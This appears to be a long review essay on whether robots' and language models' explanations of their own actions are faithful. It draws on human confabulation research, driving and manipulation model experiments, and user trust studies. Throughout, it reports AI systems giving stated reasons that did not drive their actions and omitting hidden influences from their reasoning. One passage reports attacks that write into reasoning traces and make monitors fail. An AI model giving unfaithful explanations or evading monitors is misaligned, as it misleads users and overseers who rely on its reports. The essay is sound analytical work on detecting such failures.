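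Other recent studies compare a robot's explanations with what the researchers consider correct. In *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), researchers read 10% of the explanations and found them truthful, as they had expected, because they had given the language model carefully selected information about the robot. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) scores a robot's answers against expected answers prepared for each scene. Both methods can catch an answer that contradicts the known facts, but neither can reveal that an explanation omits the real cause of an action if those facts don't include that cause.

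### The comparison with people

People often explain their own actions without knowing what caused them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when the researchers asked for reasons, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked about it directly.

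In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. On average, the word pairs doubled how often students gave the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Asked why they had named Tide, students said, for example, that it was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it. They hardly ever mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all the students could remember them.

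Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked about such influences answer from a theory about what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs, not from a memory of how they decided. In several of the studies, people who had only read a description of the experiment made much the same mistakes as those who had taken part.

A person who doesn't know the answer to a question but offers one anyway, without intending to deceive, is usually said to confabulate. *Stranger than Fiction* defines confabulation this way. A robot that explains its turns with a separate simulator does something similar, but a robot that can model its listener could also mislead her deliberately if somebody designed it to.

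The human evidence is less clear-cut than its reputation suggests. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that position may have been only one of several causes, and that people may have denied its effect to avoid looking foolish. They also thought people can be right about their reasons when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) called the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's paper mixed, because it was perhaps the most cited article in recent consciousness studies but no experimental research programme was continuing its work.

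*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy article, argues that sceptics who draw on the stocking experiment confuse the process of deciding with the causes of that process. A person might know that they compared the stockings and chose one pair without knowing that its position influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson themselves allowed for part of this. They accepted that people know what they are attending to and what their current sensations are, as *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out. Similarly, a robot's log can accurately record what the engine predicted and chose without showing why a sensor reading was wrong.

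Two other psychologists, Ericsson and Simon, argued in 1984 that people's verbal reports about their thinking should again count as a rich source of data (quoted in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*). They preferred having people think aloud during a task to questioning them afterwards. The equivalent for a robot is to store its predictions as it makes them.

Engineers can test a robot's explanations more thoroughly than psychologists can test a person's, because they can save the robot's exact state and rerun the decision with one thing changed. They could also use Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders, by describing the living room to somebody who has no access to the robot's log and asking why the robot turned. If the outsider and the robot agree on the true cause, that shows little, because some causes are easy to guess. But if both keep citing the walking frame on mornings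 when the sunlight caused the turn, the robot's explanations probably come from a general idea of why robots turn rather than a record of its own decisions.

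## Do robots that reason in words act for the reasons they state?

A robot that writes down its reasons before it moves can't be making them up in hindsight, but those reasons may still have had no effect on what it did. If a woman asks her home-care robot why it went round the rug, it can read out a sentence it wrote before it moved: "The rug has a fold in it, so I will go round." The robot might have gone round the rug even if it had written something else.

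### How a movement can bypass the text

A vision-language-action model of this kind writes its reasoning trace first, then chooses a movement with the trace added to its input. Foutter and colleagues write this as

π(a, z | o) = π(a | z, o) × π(z | o).

Here π is the model, o is what it observes, z is the trace and a is the movement. The left side is the chance that the model writes a particular trace and makes a particular movement. It equals the chance of that trace given the observation, multiplied by the chance that the model then makes that movement given both the trace and the observation.

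The model can choose a movement without relying on the text because it still has the images. Suppose a robot facing a patch of sunlight on the floor turns left 95% of the time when its trace mentions an obstacle (the numbers are invented). If it also turns left 95% of the time when its trace says the path is clear, the text makes no difference to the turn. If the figure drops to 10%, the text has a large effect. The equation allows both cases because it follows from the rules of probability and holds for any system that writes before it moves.

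Foutter and colleagues argue that a fully faithful trace would form a chain. The images would lead to a description of the scene (z₁), the description to a justification (z₂), the justification to a decision (z₃), and the decision to the movement:

π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) × p(z₂ | z₁) × p(z₃ | z₂) × p(a | z₃).

The images now appear only in the first term, so they can affect the movement only through the words. If someone replaced the decision "keep to the lane" with "turn right", a car with such a model would have to turn right, even if the images supported keeping to the lane.

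It is probably too strict to require that everything a home robot does depend on its written reasoning. No sentence of reasonable length can describe exactly where the side of a glass is, so the arm needs the images to grasp it. It seems fairer to require this only of choices a person might question, such as which glass to fetch or which way to go round the rug.

### Better driving without better reasoning

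Foutter and colleagues call reasoning functional if it improves what the model does, and faithful if it reflects how the model selects its action. The Gemini Robotics team's results showed that its model's reasoning was functional, but not whether it was faithful.

Foutter and colleagues tested whether the written reasoning and the driving improve together in Alpamayo, a family of Nvidia driving models that write a short account of the road before they predict a path. They compared a version trained on annotated examples with one trained further by reinforcement learning. An annotator read both versions' reasoning for 200 scenes and judged whether the texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The team then checked which version's path was closer to the one the human driver had taken.

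The version with further training often predicted a better path even when its reasoning was unchanged or worse. But the car's predicted sideways position improved most reliably when the reasoning improved too. Foutter and colleagues call the result inconclusive, which seems right for 200 scenes split into several categories. It does suggest that a maker can't assume a robot's explanations have improved just because its performance has.

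### Pinocchio, a critic of reasoning traces

Mechanistic faithfulness requires that the text of a trace help produce the robot's movement, and the way to establish this is to change the text and see what happens to the movement. An observer can judge behavioural faithfulness by reading the trace and watching whether the movement matches it.

Foutter and colleagues wanted to train a model to be more faithful. Changing the text over and over during training would have been impractical, so they settled for a behavioural check with five questions:

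- Does the description fit the scene?
- Does the justification follow from the description?
- Does the decision follow from the justification?
- Does the movement carry out the decision?
- Does the movement fit the justification?

A trace is consistent only if the answer to all five is yes. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness, because if the movement came from the text, the steps would fit together. It isn't sufficient, because a model could choose its movement directly from the images and also write text that matches. Suppose the rug has a fold in it, but the home-care robot turns because of a patch of sunlight beside the fold. The explanation "The rug has a fold in it, so I will go round" would pass all five checks and still be wrong.

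The team trained a critic, Pinocchio, to answer the five questions, using labels that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had given to thousands of traces, some real and some deliberately flawed. To check these labels, four people labelled 100 of the traces. Gemini's labels matched the majority's on 87% to 95% of them, depending on the question. During further training, a driving model then received rewards for paths close to the human driver's and for reasoning that Pinocchio rated consistent.

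The team tested the result on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States:

| What the training rewarded | Reasoning consistent overall | Movement fits the justification |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Accurate paths | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Reasoning that matches an expert's | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Accurate paths and Pinocchio's approval | 61.4% | 71.1% |

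Gaining Pinocchio's approval reduced path accuracy only slightly, with an error about 4% higher than that of the model trained for accurate paths. But almost four in ten responses from the best model still failed the overall check, and that model was worse at describing the scene than the one trained to match an expert's reasoning (69.2% against 76.9%).

Gemini also scored the final test, and the model had been trained to score well with a critic that was itself trained with Gemini. The human check suggests that Gemini's judgements are reasonable, but some of the model's lead over the others may come from matching Gemini's scoring tendencies instead of from better reasoning.

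### What happened in the 66 altered scenes

In a harder test, Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to edit a hazard into 66 of the German scenes, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle coming the wrong way or a falling cyclist. Each hazard should have changed both what the model wrote and how the car moved. They again used Gemini as the judge.

The model trained with Pinocchio responded correctly in both respects in 7.6% of scenes, against 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes against three, a difference that could easily be chance, though Foutter and colleagues describe it as 1.6 times better. They acknowledge that all the models scored low and need much improvement, and that none had been trained on AI-generated images.

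In one scene, Alpamayo wrote that it would yield to the cyclist, then steered without slowing down. The model trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down, then sped up. A home robot that says "I will wait for you" and keeps moving is more dangerous than one that says nothing, because the user may step in front of it.

The opposite failure was also common. In the model trained with Pinocchio, the planned path responded to the hazard in 31.8% of scenes, but the reasoning did so in only 18.2%. So in at least nine scenes, the path responded to a hazard that the text did not properly take into account. A passenger who asked the reason for the movement would not have found a good answer in the trace.

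### Giving a robot the right reasoning

Other researchers have changed the robot's written reasoning, with results that seem contradictory at first. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied DeepThinkVLA, a model for robot arms that writes a new reasoning trace before every ten steps of movement. They used ten simulated tabletop tasks, such as turning on a stove. All ten share the same scene, so the images don't show which task the robot is supposed to do.

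With the correct instruction, the model succeeded in 97.3% of runs. When the instruction named the wrong object, the model reasoned about that object, and success fell to 11.5%. The team then kept the wrong instruction but supplied the reasoning trace the model would have written from the correct one. Success rose to 59.3%, with improvement on all ten tasks. This shows that the reasoning text affected the robot's movement.

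The recovery was only partial. Before running the test, Trinh and colleagues had predicted that success would end up 5 to 15 points below the normal level, but it ended up 38 points below. The test also made two changes at once, removing a wrong trace and supplying a right one. A run with the wrong instruction and no trace would have shown how much each change contributed.

Trinh and colleagues describe earlier work by Zawalski and colleagues, who introduced embodied chain of thought and let people correct a robot's written reasoning during a task. The corrections raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

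Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, also corrected DeepThinkVLA's reasoning, but left the instruction alone. They built a second model that reads the trace as it appears and steers it away from likely mistakes. This worked well on the text. The share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, according to a language model that acted as judge. But the robot didn't get better at its tasks:

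| | Trinh and colleagues | Karnik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Wrong | Correct |
| Success with the model's own trace | 11.5% | 78.9% |
| Success with a corrected trace | 59.3% | 78.3% |

The text did have some effect in the second experiment. Correcting it changed the outcome of 145 of the 1,509 runs, turning 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures. In a smaller test with 100 runs, the robot succeeded 86 times with its own text, 89 with correct text and 91 with no text. These differences are too small to show that any of the three conditions is better than the others.

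Karnik and colleagues also checked whether the gripper's movements matched the reasoning trace. When the trace included an intention to grasp or release something, the gripper moved accordingly in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and hardly moved in the rest. The cases with little movement aren't necessarily signs of unfaithful reasoning, because the measurement covers only the next ten steps and the arm may still be on its way to the object. Opposite movements, such as closing the gripper when the trace reads "release", are harder to reconcile with faithful reasoning.

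### How both results can be true

The two experiments differ in what the robot could learn without the trace. A toy model shows why this matters. Suppose that a robot reaches for the object on its left if this total is above zero, and for the one on its right if it is below zero:

total = 4 × (images and instruction) + 1 × (trace).

Each input counts as +1 if it favours the left object, −1 if it favours the right one, and 0 if it favours neither. The weights are invented.

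If the images and the instruction favour the left object, the total is 5 with a correct trace and 3 with a wrong one. The robot reaches left either way, so correcting the trace doesn't change its action. This resembles the experiment by Karnik and colleagues, in which the instruction already specified the action.

If the images and instruction favour neither object, the trace determines which one the robot acts on. This is closer to the experiment by Trinh and colleagues, where the scene suited all ten tasks and the wrong instruction often named something that wasn't there. When a wrong instruction did name another object in the scene, it could outweigh the correct trace, which may partly explain why the recovery was incomplete.

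The kind of statement probably matters too. According to Karnik and colleagues, earlier work found that DeepThinkVLA's movements were sensitive to which object the text names, but not to the order of the steps or to words about position. So "I am reaching for the glass" might reflect what guides the arm, while "I am now opening my gripper" in the same trace does not. A user who has seen the robot pick up the glass it named would have no reason to suspect that the second statement is less reliable.

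This is a problem for explanations. A trace has the most influence when the robot lacks other information, but on an ordinary day, like the one the woman's question about the rug concerns, the images and the instruction give the robot nearly all the information it needs.

### Do driving models follow their stated plans?

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, measured how much the meaning of the text matters in four driving models. They changed the decision stated in a model's reasoning, left the images alone, and measured how far the predicted path moved. Because a model might react to any change of wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning:

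effect of meaning = change with a new decision − change with a paraphrase.

They then compared this with the effect of blanking the cameras. The largest effect of meaning, in Alpamayo 1.5, was only 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras. In two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, the average was 3.26%. Removing their text or replacing it with meaningless filler had a larger effect, 15.65% on average, so these models seem to depend more on having some text than on its meaning.

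The team also compared the direction stated in each model's unaltered reasoning with the side on which the predicted path ended:

| Model | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA, first set of scenes | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, second set of scenes | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) |

AutoVLA's text nearly always matches the path it takes, but changing the text hardly changes the path. Most likely, both follow from the same images and driving instructions. If the text reads "turning left", a passenger can rely on the car turning left, but should be more careful about any reason given with it.

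Alpamayo 1.5's path depends more on its text than AutoVLA's does, but the direction it states matches its path no more often than chance. Some of the mismatches may come from how Manalu and colleagues measured direction. If a car nudges left within its lane on a road that bends right, its path could still end on the right.

Whether Alpamayo 1.5 acts on its reasoning appears to depend on what the reasoning is about, and the evidence is more favourable for braking. In one scene described by Karnik and colleagues, the model was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow but reasoned that the light for traffic going straight on was green, and it kept going. With corrected reasoning, it slowed towards a stop. On 300 difficult simulated drives, steering the text towards correct reasoning cut the share with a collision from 15.3% to 10.7%. The model also wrote more than twice as many statements about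 braking and slowed more in total after them.

Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a parked truck, and ran the model again. The new reasoning no longer mentioned the object, which is encouraging because it shows that the text responds to the camera images. But the new path didn't always match the new reasoning.

A model may also explain a road scene well without driving accordingly. The questions in *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) separate things that affect the car now, such as a green light, from things that could soon affect it, such as a pedestrian beside a crossing, and things that are merely visible, such as a parked car. The walking frame belongs in the last group on mornings when sunlight causes the turn. Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving models and three general ones. The best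 answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. When the researchers changed the situation, models that answered better didn't tend to produce more accurate paths. The comparison shows that fluent talk about causes is poor evidence of how a model will act, though it can't show whether any single trace is faithful.

### Checking the plan before the robot moves

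A robot could also check its movements against its own words before it carries them out. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, built such a check for a simulated robot arm. In one example, the robot's plan is to pick up a tin of soup, but the movement it generates would pick up the cream cheese. The check works as follows:

1. The model writes the next step of its plan.
2. It generates ten candidate movements for that step.
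3. A simulator predicts how each would end.
4. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, compares the predicted result with the written plan.
5. The robot carries out the first movement that passes.

This method is similar to Winfield's consequence engine, but it checks candidate actions against the robot's own plan instead of checking them for danger. It raised success by up to 15% over earlier methods on tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways. When the team changed the background and camera angle, the robot succeeded 45% of the time, over 17 percentage points more than the next best method.

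The check makes the text influence what the robot does, because a movement that doesn't fit the plan is less likely to go ahead. A user could therefore put more trust in "I am going to pick up the soup", but she would learn nothing new about why the robot planned to do so. If the home-care robot writes "The rug has a fold in it, so I will go round", the check can confirm that it will go round, but not that the fold is the reason.

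The check can also miss problems during a movement because, to save time, GPT-4o is given only the image from the start of the task and the predicted final image. It could therefore approve a movement that reaches the right place but passes too close to somebody. Wu and colleagues add that GPT-4o makes mistakes, especially about fine contact between gripper and object, and that the method fails if all ten candidates are bad. The method also needs a simulator. The experiments used exact copies of the simulated world, but no such copy exists for a real living room. Wu and colleagues suggest that a real robot would use a learned model of its surroundings or a digital twin.

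### The reasoning that helps the robot is not what the user needs

What a robot gains from writing depends on what it writes. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), from Tsinghua University, Xiaomi Robotics and other institutions, compared different kinds of text on a set of simulated tasks. Without any reasoning, the model succeeded 19.0% of the time. The changes in success were:

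| What the model wrote before acting | Change in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The goal | −1.2 |
| An explanation of its reasoning | −1.0 |
| The next movement of the gripper | +4.1 |
| The next movement and an explanation | +5.2 |
| All eight kinds of text and coordinates | +8.2 |

The woman would want to hear the goal and the explanation, but these alone didn't improve the robot's performance. A description of the gripper's next movement did, though it would hardly interest her. A company that chooses its robot's reasoning by what improves performance may therefore get text that is of little use as an explanation.

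A robot trained on written reasoning may produce no text when it acts. One study found that adding more reasoning data eventually made a model worse if it had to write before acting, because mistakes in the text carried over into the movements. This suggests that the text in such a model does influence the action. The study's best model, ERVLA, learned from written reasoning during training and then acted without writing any. Its success rate on one benchmark was 86.9%, compared with 70.8% for a version that had never learned from written reasoning.

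ERVLA may have learned something useful from the reasoning text, but a user can't read what it learned. If someone turned text generation back on to answer the user's question, the answer would come from a different mode of running the model than the one that moved the arm.

### Explanations that a language model writes from the log

A separate language model can read a robot's log and compose fluent answers from it, even if the robot writes no trace. This works for almost any robot that keeps a log, whatever its controller. The answers can be truthful if researchers select the information carefully, as they did in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*.

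A less careful selection leaves room for guesswork. On the morning when sunlight makes the home-care robot turn, its log might read like this (the entries are invented):

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Goal: bring water to armchair |
| 09:14:05 | Map: walking frame 1.2 metres ahead |
| 09:14:06 | Distance sensor: 35 centimetres |
| 09:14:06 | Action: turn left |

If the woman asks why the robot turned, the language model may well answer, "I turned left to avoid your walking frame." Every word in that answer has some basis in the log, but the log doesn't support the claim, because the sensor detected something much closer than the frame. The language model was trained on many sentences about people going round things, and the frame is the only thing in the log that a person might go round. A better answer would be, "My sensor detected something 35 centimetres ahead, but I don't know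 what it was."

Engineers can make such guesses less likely. They could require the language model to cite a log entry for every claim, and have a second program reject any claim that its entry doesn't support. They could also change the sensor reading to two metres in a copy of the log and ask the model again. If the answer stays the same, it didn't depend on the reading.

These measures only tie the explanation to the log, and the log may not contain the cause. Suppose that it records the real cause of 80% of the robot's turns, and the language model reports that cause correctly 90% of the time. Then

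0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72,

so 28% of the explanations would leave out the cause or get it wrong, and they would sound just like the others. With a neural network in control, the log may contain only images and movements, and the language model has to infer the reason much as a bystander would. If the log includes a reasoning trace, the language model will probably repeat it in smoother words. That makes an unfaithful trace more convincing without making it any more faithful.

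### What language models leave out of their reasoning

Researchers tested the stated reasoning of language models before that of robots. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models sample multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions too, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% across 13 tasks. In their written reasoning, they gave other grounds for choosing A and almost never mentioned the pattern.

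Models that write long reasoning before they answer have the same problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models have since had successors, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but the method is still useful. An engineer could test a robot in a similar way by changing something in the room that affects its movements and then checking whether its reasoning mentions it.

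A reasoning trace can still be informative when it omits an influence on the model. Manalu and colleagues cite recent work that cautions against judging a model's faithfulness solely by its failure to mention an influence. The model may have followed every step it wrote and also been influenced by a hint it didn't mention.

The difficulty of the task also matters. Trinh and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, who argue that the important steps have to appear in the text when a language model can't solve a problem without writing out its reasoning. In the study's experiment, a wrong step in the text led to a wrong final answer. This fits the results for robots, where the trace mattered most when it held information that the robot couldn't get elsewhere. A robot can turn aside for an obstacle without writing anything, so it is unlikely to depend on a trace to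 do so.

Newer results give reason for caution about monitors, the programs that read traces and raise an alarm. In a 2026 study that Trinh and colleagues also describe, Shiromani and Richter assumed that an attacker could write directly into the reasoning. They found that the monitors' average performance collapsed on the inputs where no other defence remained. A monitor with a good average score on a robot's traces could likewise fail in the few situations that matter most.

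### Can a model report its own internal states?

Researchers can also ask a model directly what is going on inside it and compare the answer with its activations. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, from 2025, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as children learn at school. That method gives the right sum, but the model hadn't used it. The people who explained their choice of stockings made a similar mistake.

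Models are sometimes right about their own states, though. Later in 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He found the activation pattern for a concept, added it while the model was doing something else, and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time in the best setting. The concept appeared nowhere in the text, so the model couldn't have got it from there. But a robot that correctly reported one internal state in five would be of little use to the woman, especially if she couldn't tell which reports were correct.

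When researchers artificially produce the activations for "person ahead" in a home robot to see whether it turns in an empty room, they could also ask it what it has detected. If it swerved and answered "a person", its report would at least agree with the state that affected its steering, whereas if it said that the floor was uneven, that explanation would have come from something other than that state.

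## Can people tell a faithful explanation from a convincing one?

An engineer can check a robot's explanation by editing its reasoning trace or a stored prediction and seeing whether the robot moves differently. A woman using the robot at home can't run these tests, so when it says "I went round your walking frame", she has to decide whether to believe it, and therefore whether to move the frame out of its way.

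### Calibrated trust

A user's trust is calibrated if she relies on the robot when it is right and not when it is wrong. Papagni (2022), in *Explainable artificial agents*, sums this up as trusting it "not too much, not too little". *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) argues that people's trust should match what the system can do, so more trust isn't better in itself.

Suppose that over a month the robot gives three people the same set of answers, half of them right (the numbers are invented):

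| Person | Right answers relied on | Wrong answers relied on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | 95% | 95% | 0 points |
| Her son | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| A visitor | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

The woman would probably give the robot the highest trust rating. But she is no better than the visitor at telling a right answer from a wrong one, and only her son's trust is even roughly calibrated. If a new style of explanation raised both of the visitor's figures to 95%, it would score very well on a questionnaire, although he still couldn't tell the answers apart.

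Robot studies often use such questionnaires. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.949 between people's trust in a robot and their satisfaction with its explanations, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. It was similarly strong for all three kinds of explanation tested. Ratings this closely correlated may both reflect one general impression of the robot, and neither measures whether that impression is justified.

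Researchers can learn more from what people do, for example by asking them to predict the robot's next action. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), participants learn how two simulated robots behave, one of them a taxi that delivers a package while avoiding mud. They then predict what the robots will do in places the participants haven't seen, so they can't answer from memory.

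Another option is to have people bet, as Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) did in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*. They showed people videos of a robot picking things up and putting them down, and after each video had them bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. If both bets pay the same, backing the robot makes sense only if it succeeds more than half the time. Researchers can also ask people to watch for errors, and measure how many they catch and how soon they step in.

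### Confidence without accuracy

To support the IEEE 7001 drafters' warning that explanations could make people over-confident, Winfield and colleagues cited a study of professionals. In that study, *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using two tools that help people understand machine-learning models, and surveyed another 197. The data scientists over-trusted and misused the tools, and few could accurately describe what the tools' displays showed. The study mainly examined how experts use explanations, so it doesn't show how much confidence the explanations added. But if people who build such models misread the displays, the woman probably wouldn't read a similar display on her robot any better.

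A newer experiment compares several kinds of explanation, though on a screen and not with a robot. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. The participants had finished secondary school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for every answer they judged correctly. There were 25 people in each group:

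| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

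Palod and colleagues' figures do not fully support their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The trace made people accept more right answers and hardly changed how many wrong ones they accepted, so it helped about as much as the two-sided arguments. One-sided arguments increased acceptance of wrong answers by only about four points. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the seven-point advantage of two-sided arguments over no explanation could easily be due to chance.

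More worryingly, Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the traces. A different model had written the one-sided arguments after DeepSeek R1 answered, so those arguments couldn't describe how DeepSeek R1 had reached its answer. The traces may be unfaithful too, but DeepSeek R1 wrote them while working towards its answer.

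When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, but their judgments were right only 55.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. Their judgments were right 66.7% of the time when they found the trace unhelpful, partly because most of those answers were wrong and distrust was often deserved.

Other screen-based studies also give little reason to expect explanations alone to calibrate trust. Palod and colleagues describe work by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often whether or not it was right. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), neither written nor visual explanations significantly improved people's ability to rely on an AI at the right times. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a position paper, cites evidence that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence instead of judging its content. If so, a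 home robot that always answers fluently could gain trust even when its answers are wrong.

### False and empty explanations

People often don't notice that an explanation is false. Palod and colleagues describe an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw only unfaithful or only genuine explanations rated a language model's answers as equally trustworthy. The woman is in the same position every day, because the robot gives her one explanation and she has no genuine one to compare it with.

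An explanation can also mislead experts by leaving something out. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 experts in the field where a model would be used said whether they would trust it enough to deploy it. Experts found the model untrustworthy when they saw how it worked, but some explanations led them to trust it. Their answers seemed to depend mainly on whether the explanation mentioned race and gender. Similarly, a robot's explanation could lead the woman to trust its obstacle detection by leaving out sunlight.

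*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that deceptive explanations can strengthen people's belief in misinformation. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites research in which plausible advice led people to trust incorrect information, especially when they knew little about the subject.

Some experiments use empty explanations, called placebic explanations. "I turned left because left was the direction I selected" sounds like a reason but gives the listener no new information. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) contrasts placebic explanations with actionable ones, which give new information that depends on how the system works. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in work by Shymanski and colleagues found the two kinds equally satisfying.

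The effect of empty explanations on trust is less consistent. *Beyond Satisfaction* describes one study in which people agreed with an AI much more often when they were given an empty explanation than when they were given none. In another, empty explanations raised trust only when people thought they came from a human. The effect of a robot with a human-sounding voice might fall somewhere in between, but experiments with text on a screen can't show whether it does.

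Drawing on the organisational theorist Karl Weick, Papagni suggests that false explanations may work because people trying to make sense of an event look for a plausible story more than an accurate one. Once the woman hears "I went round your walking frame", she has a plausible story and little reason to keep looking for the cause.

### Explanations after a failure

People particularly want an explanation when a robot fails. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), participants watched a robot called Baxter fail to hand over a cup. They didn't know the cup was slightly out of its reach. The researchers varied how the robot moved and whether it shook its head, but participants wanted an explanation in every version. When the robot shook its head without explaining the failure, it only confused them.

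Explanations can also restore trust. *When Robots Say No* (2025) tested 38 people, half of whom received an explanation after the robot had damaged their trust. By the last measurement, average trust had recovered to 7.89 with the explanation and 6.21 without it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.026).

An expressive apology may have a similar effect. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a successful delivery and fell to 57.0 after a failure. An apology with facial and vocal expressions restored much of the lost trust. Optimistic participants tended to accept a single error anyway, while pessimistic ones cared more about seeing the robot correct its behaviour.

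Restored trust is good only if the robot deserves it. Suppose the home-care robot spills the water because sunlight made it swerve, but it says that the rug slipped. The woman may trust it as much as before, and it will spill the water again on the next sunny morning. Researchers using these trust ratings would count the false explanation as a successful repair. To test whether an explanation calibrated trust, they could fix the fault for half the participants and see whether only those participants relied on the robot again.

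Violette and colleagues found that a robot can also recover its perceived reliability by succeeding, without apologising or explaining. It is reassuring that people respond to performance, but they may forgive too quickly. A success straight after a failure had the same effect on perceived reliability as a success with no failure before it, even though a robot that has succeeded in one of two attempts has a worse record than one that has succeeded in its only attempt.

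### When explanations helped people catch errors

*Mirror Eyes* (Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2025) provides the best contrary evidence from a physical robot. The robot's on-screen eyes turned towards whatever it was attending to. In one condition, each pupil also showed a live picture of that object or place, like a reflection. The researchers asked 33 people to give the robot instructions such as "put the red bottle onto the white plate" and to say "stop" if it made a mistake. In two of every three trials, the robot chose the wrong object or plate by design.

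Participants weren't told what the eyes were for, but they still stopped the robot sooner with the reflections, after 9.47 seconds on average instead of 10.32 without them. Some people interrupted about ten seconds earlier when the robot was going to use the wrong plate, because its eyes showed the plate before its arm moved there. Most seemed to notice the wrong plate early but waited for the arm movement to confirm it. Krüger and colleagues expect people to act on the reflections sooner with practice. Most participants were students and researchers in engineering and the natural sciences, so older people at home might not benefit as much.

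Knowing how a robot works can help too. In *Why robots should be technical* (2020), people had to explain what had gone wrong in three videos of interactions where a robot made an error. The group that had learned about the robot's architecture and also saw a visualisation of it gave significantly more correct explanations overall than any other group. This fits the ABOD3 experiments, in which a live display of the robot's plan nearly doubled the accuracy of people's answers.

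These studies differ from the less encouraging ones mainly in what people could check. Krüger and colleagues' participants had spoken the instruction, so they knew which plate was right and could compare it with the one shown in the robot's eyes. Most of Palod and colleagues' participants could rely only on the explanation. The few who said they immediately knew an answer judged the AI correctly 80.0% of the time without any explanation, compared with 46.7% for people who couldn't solve the problem.

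To tell whether an explanation is faithful, people need to know something about the particular case. The data scientists showed that expertise in building models isn't enough. The woman can check "I am fetching your tablets first" by seeing whether the robot comes back with them, but to check "I detected something 35 centimetres ahead" she needs the robot to show her what it detected.

The timing of an explanation may also matter. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested screen-based advice that came with a supporting explanation only when the person's trust was low. With this approach, people wrongly ignored the AI 13–31% less often, and their final decisions improved by 10–19%. In one setting, explaining every time made people with low trust ignore good advice more often, perhaps because they also saw many misleading explanations.

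### Stating uncertainty

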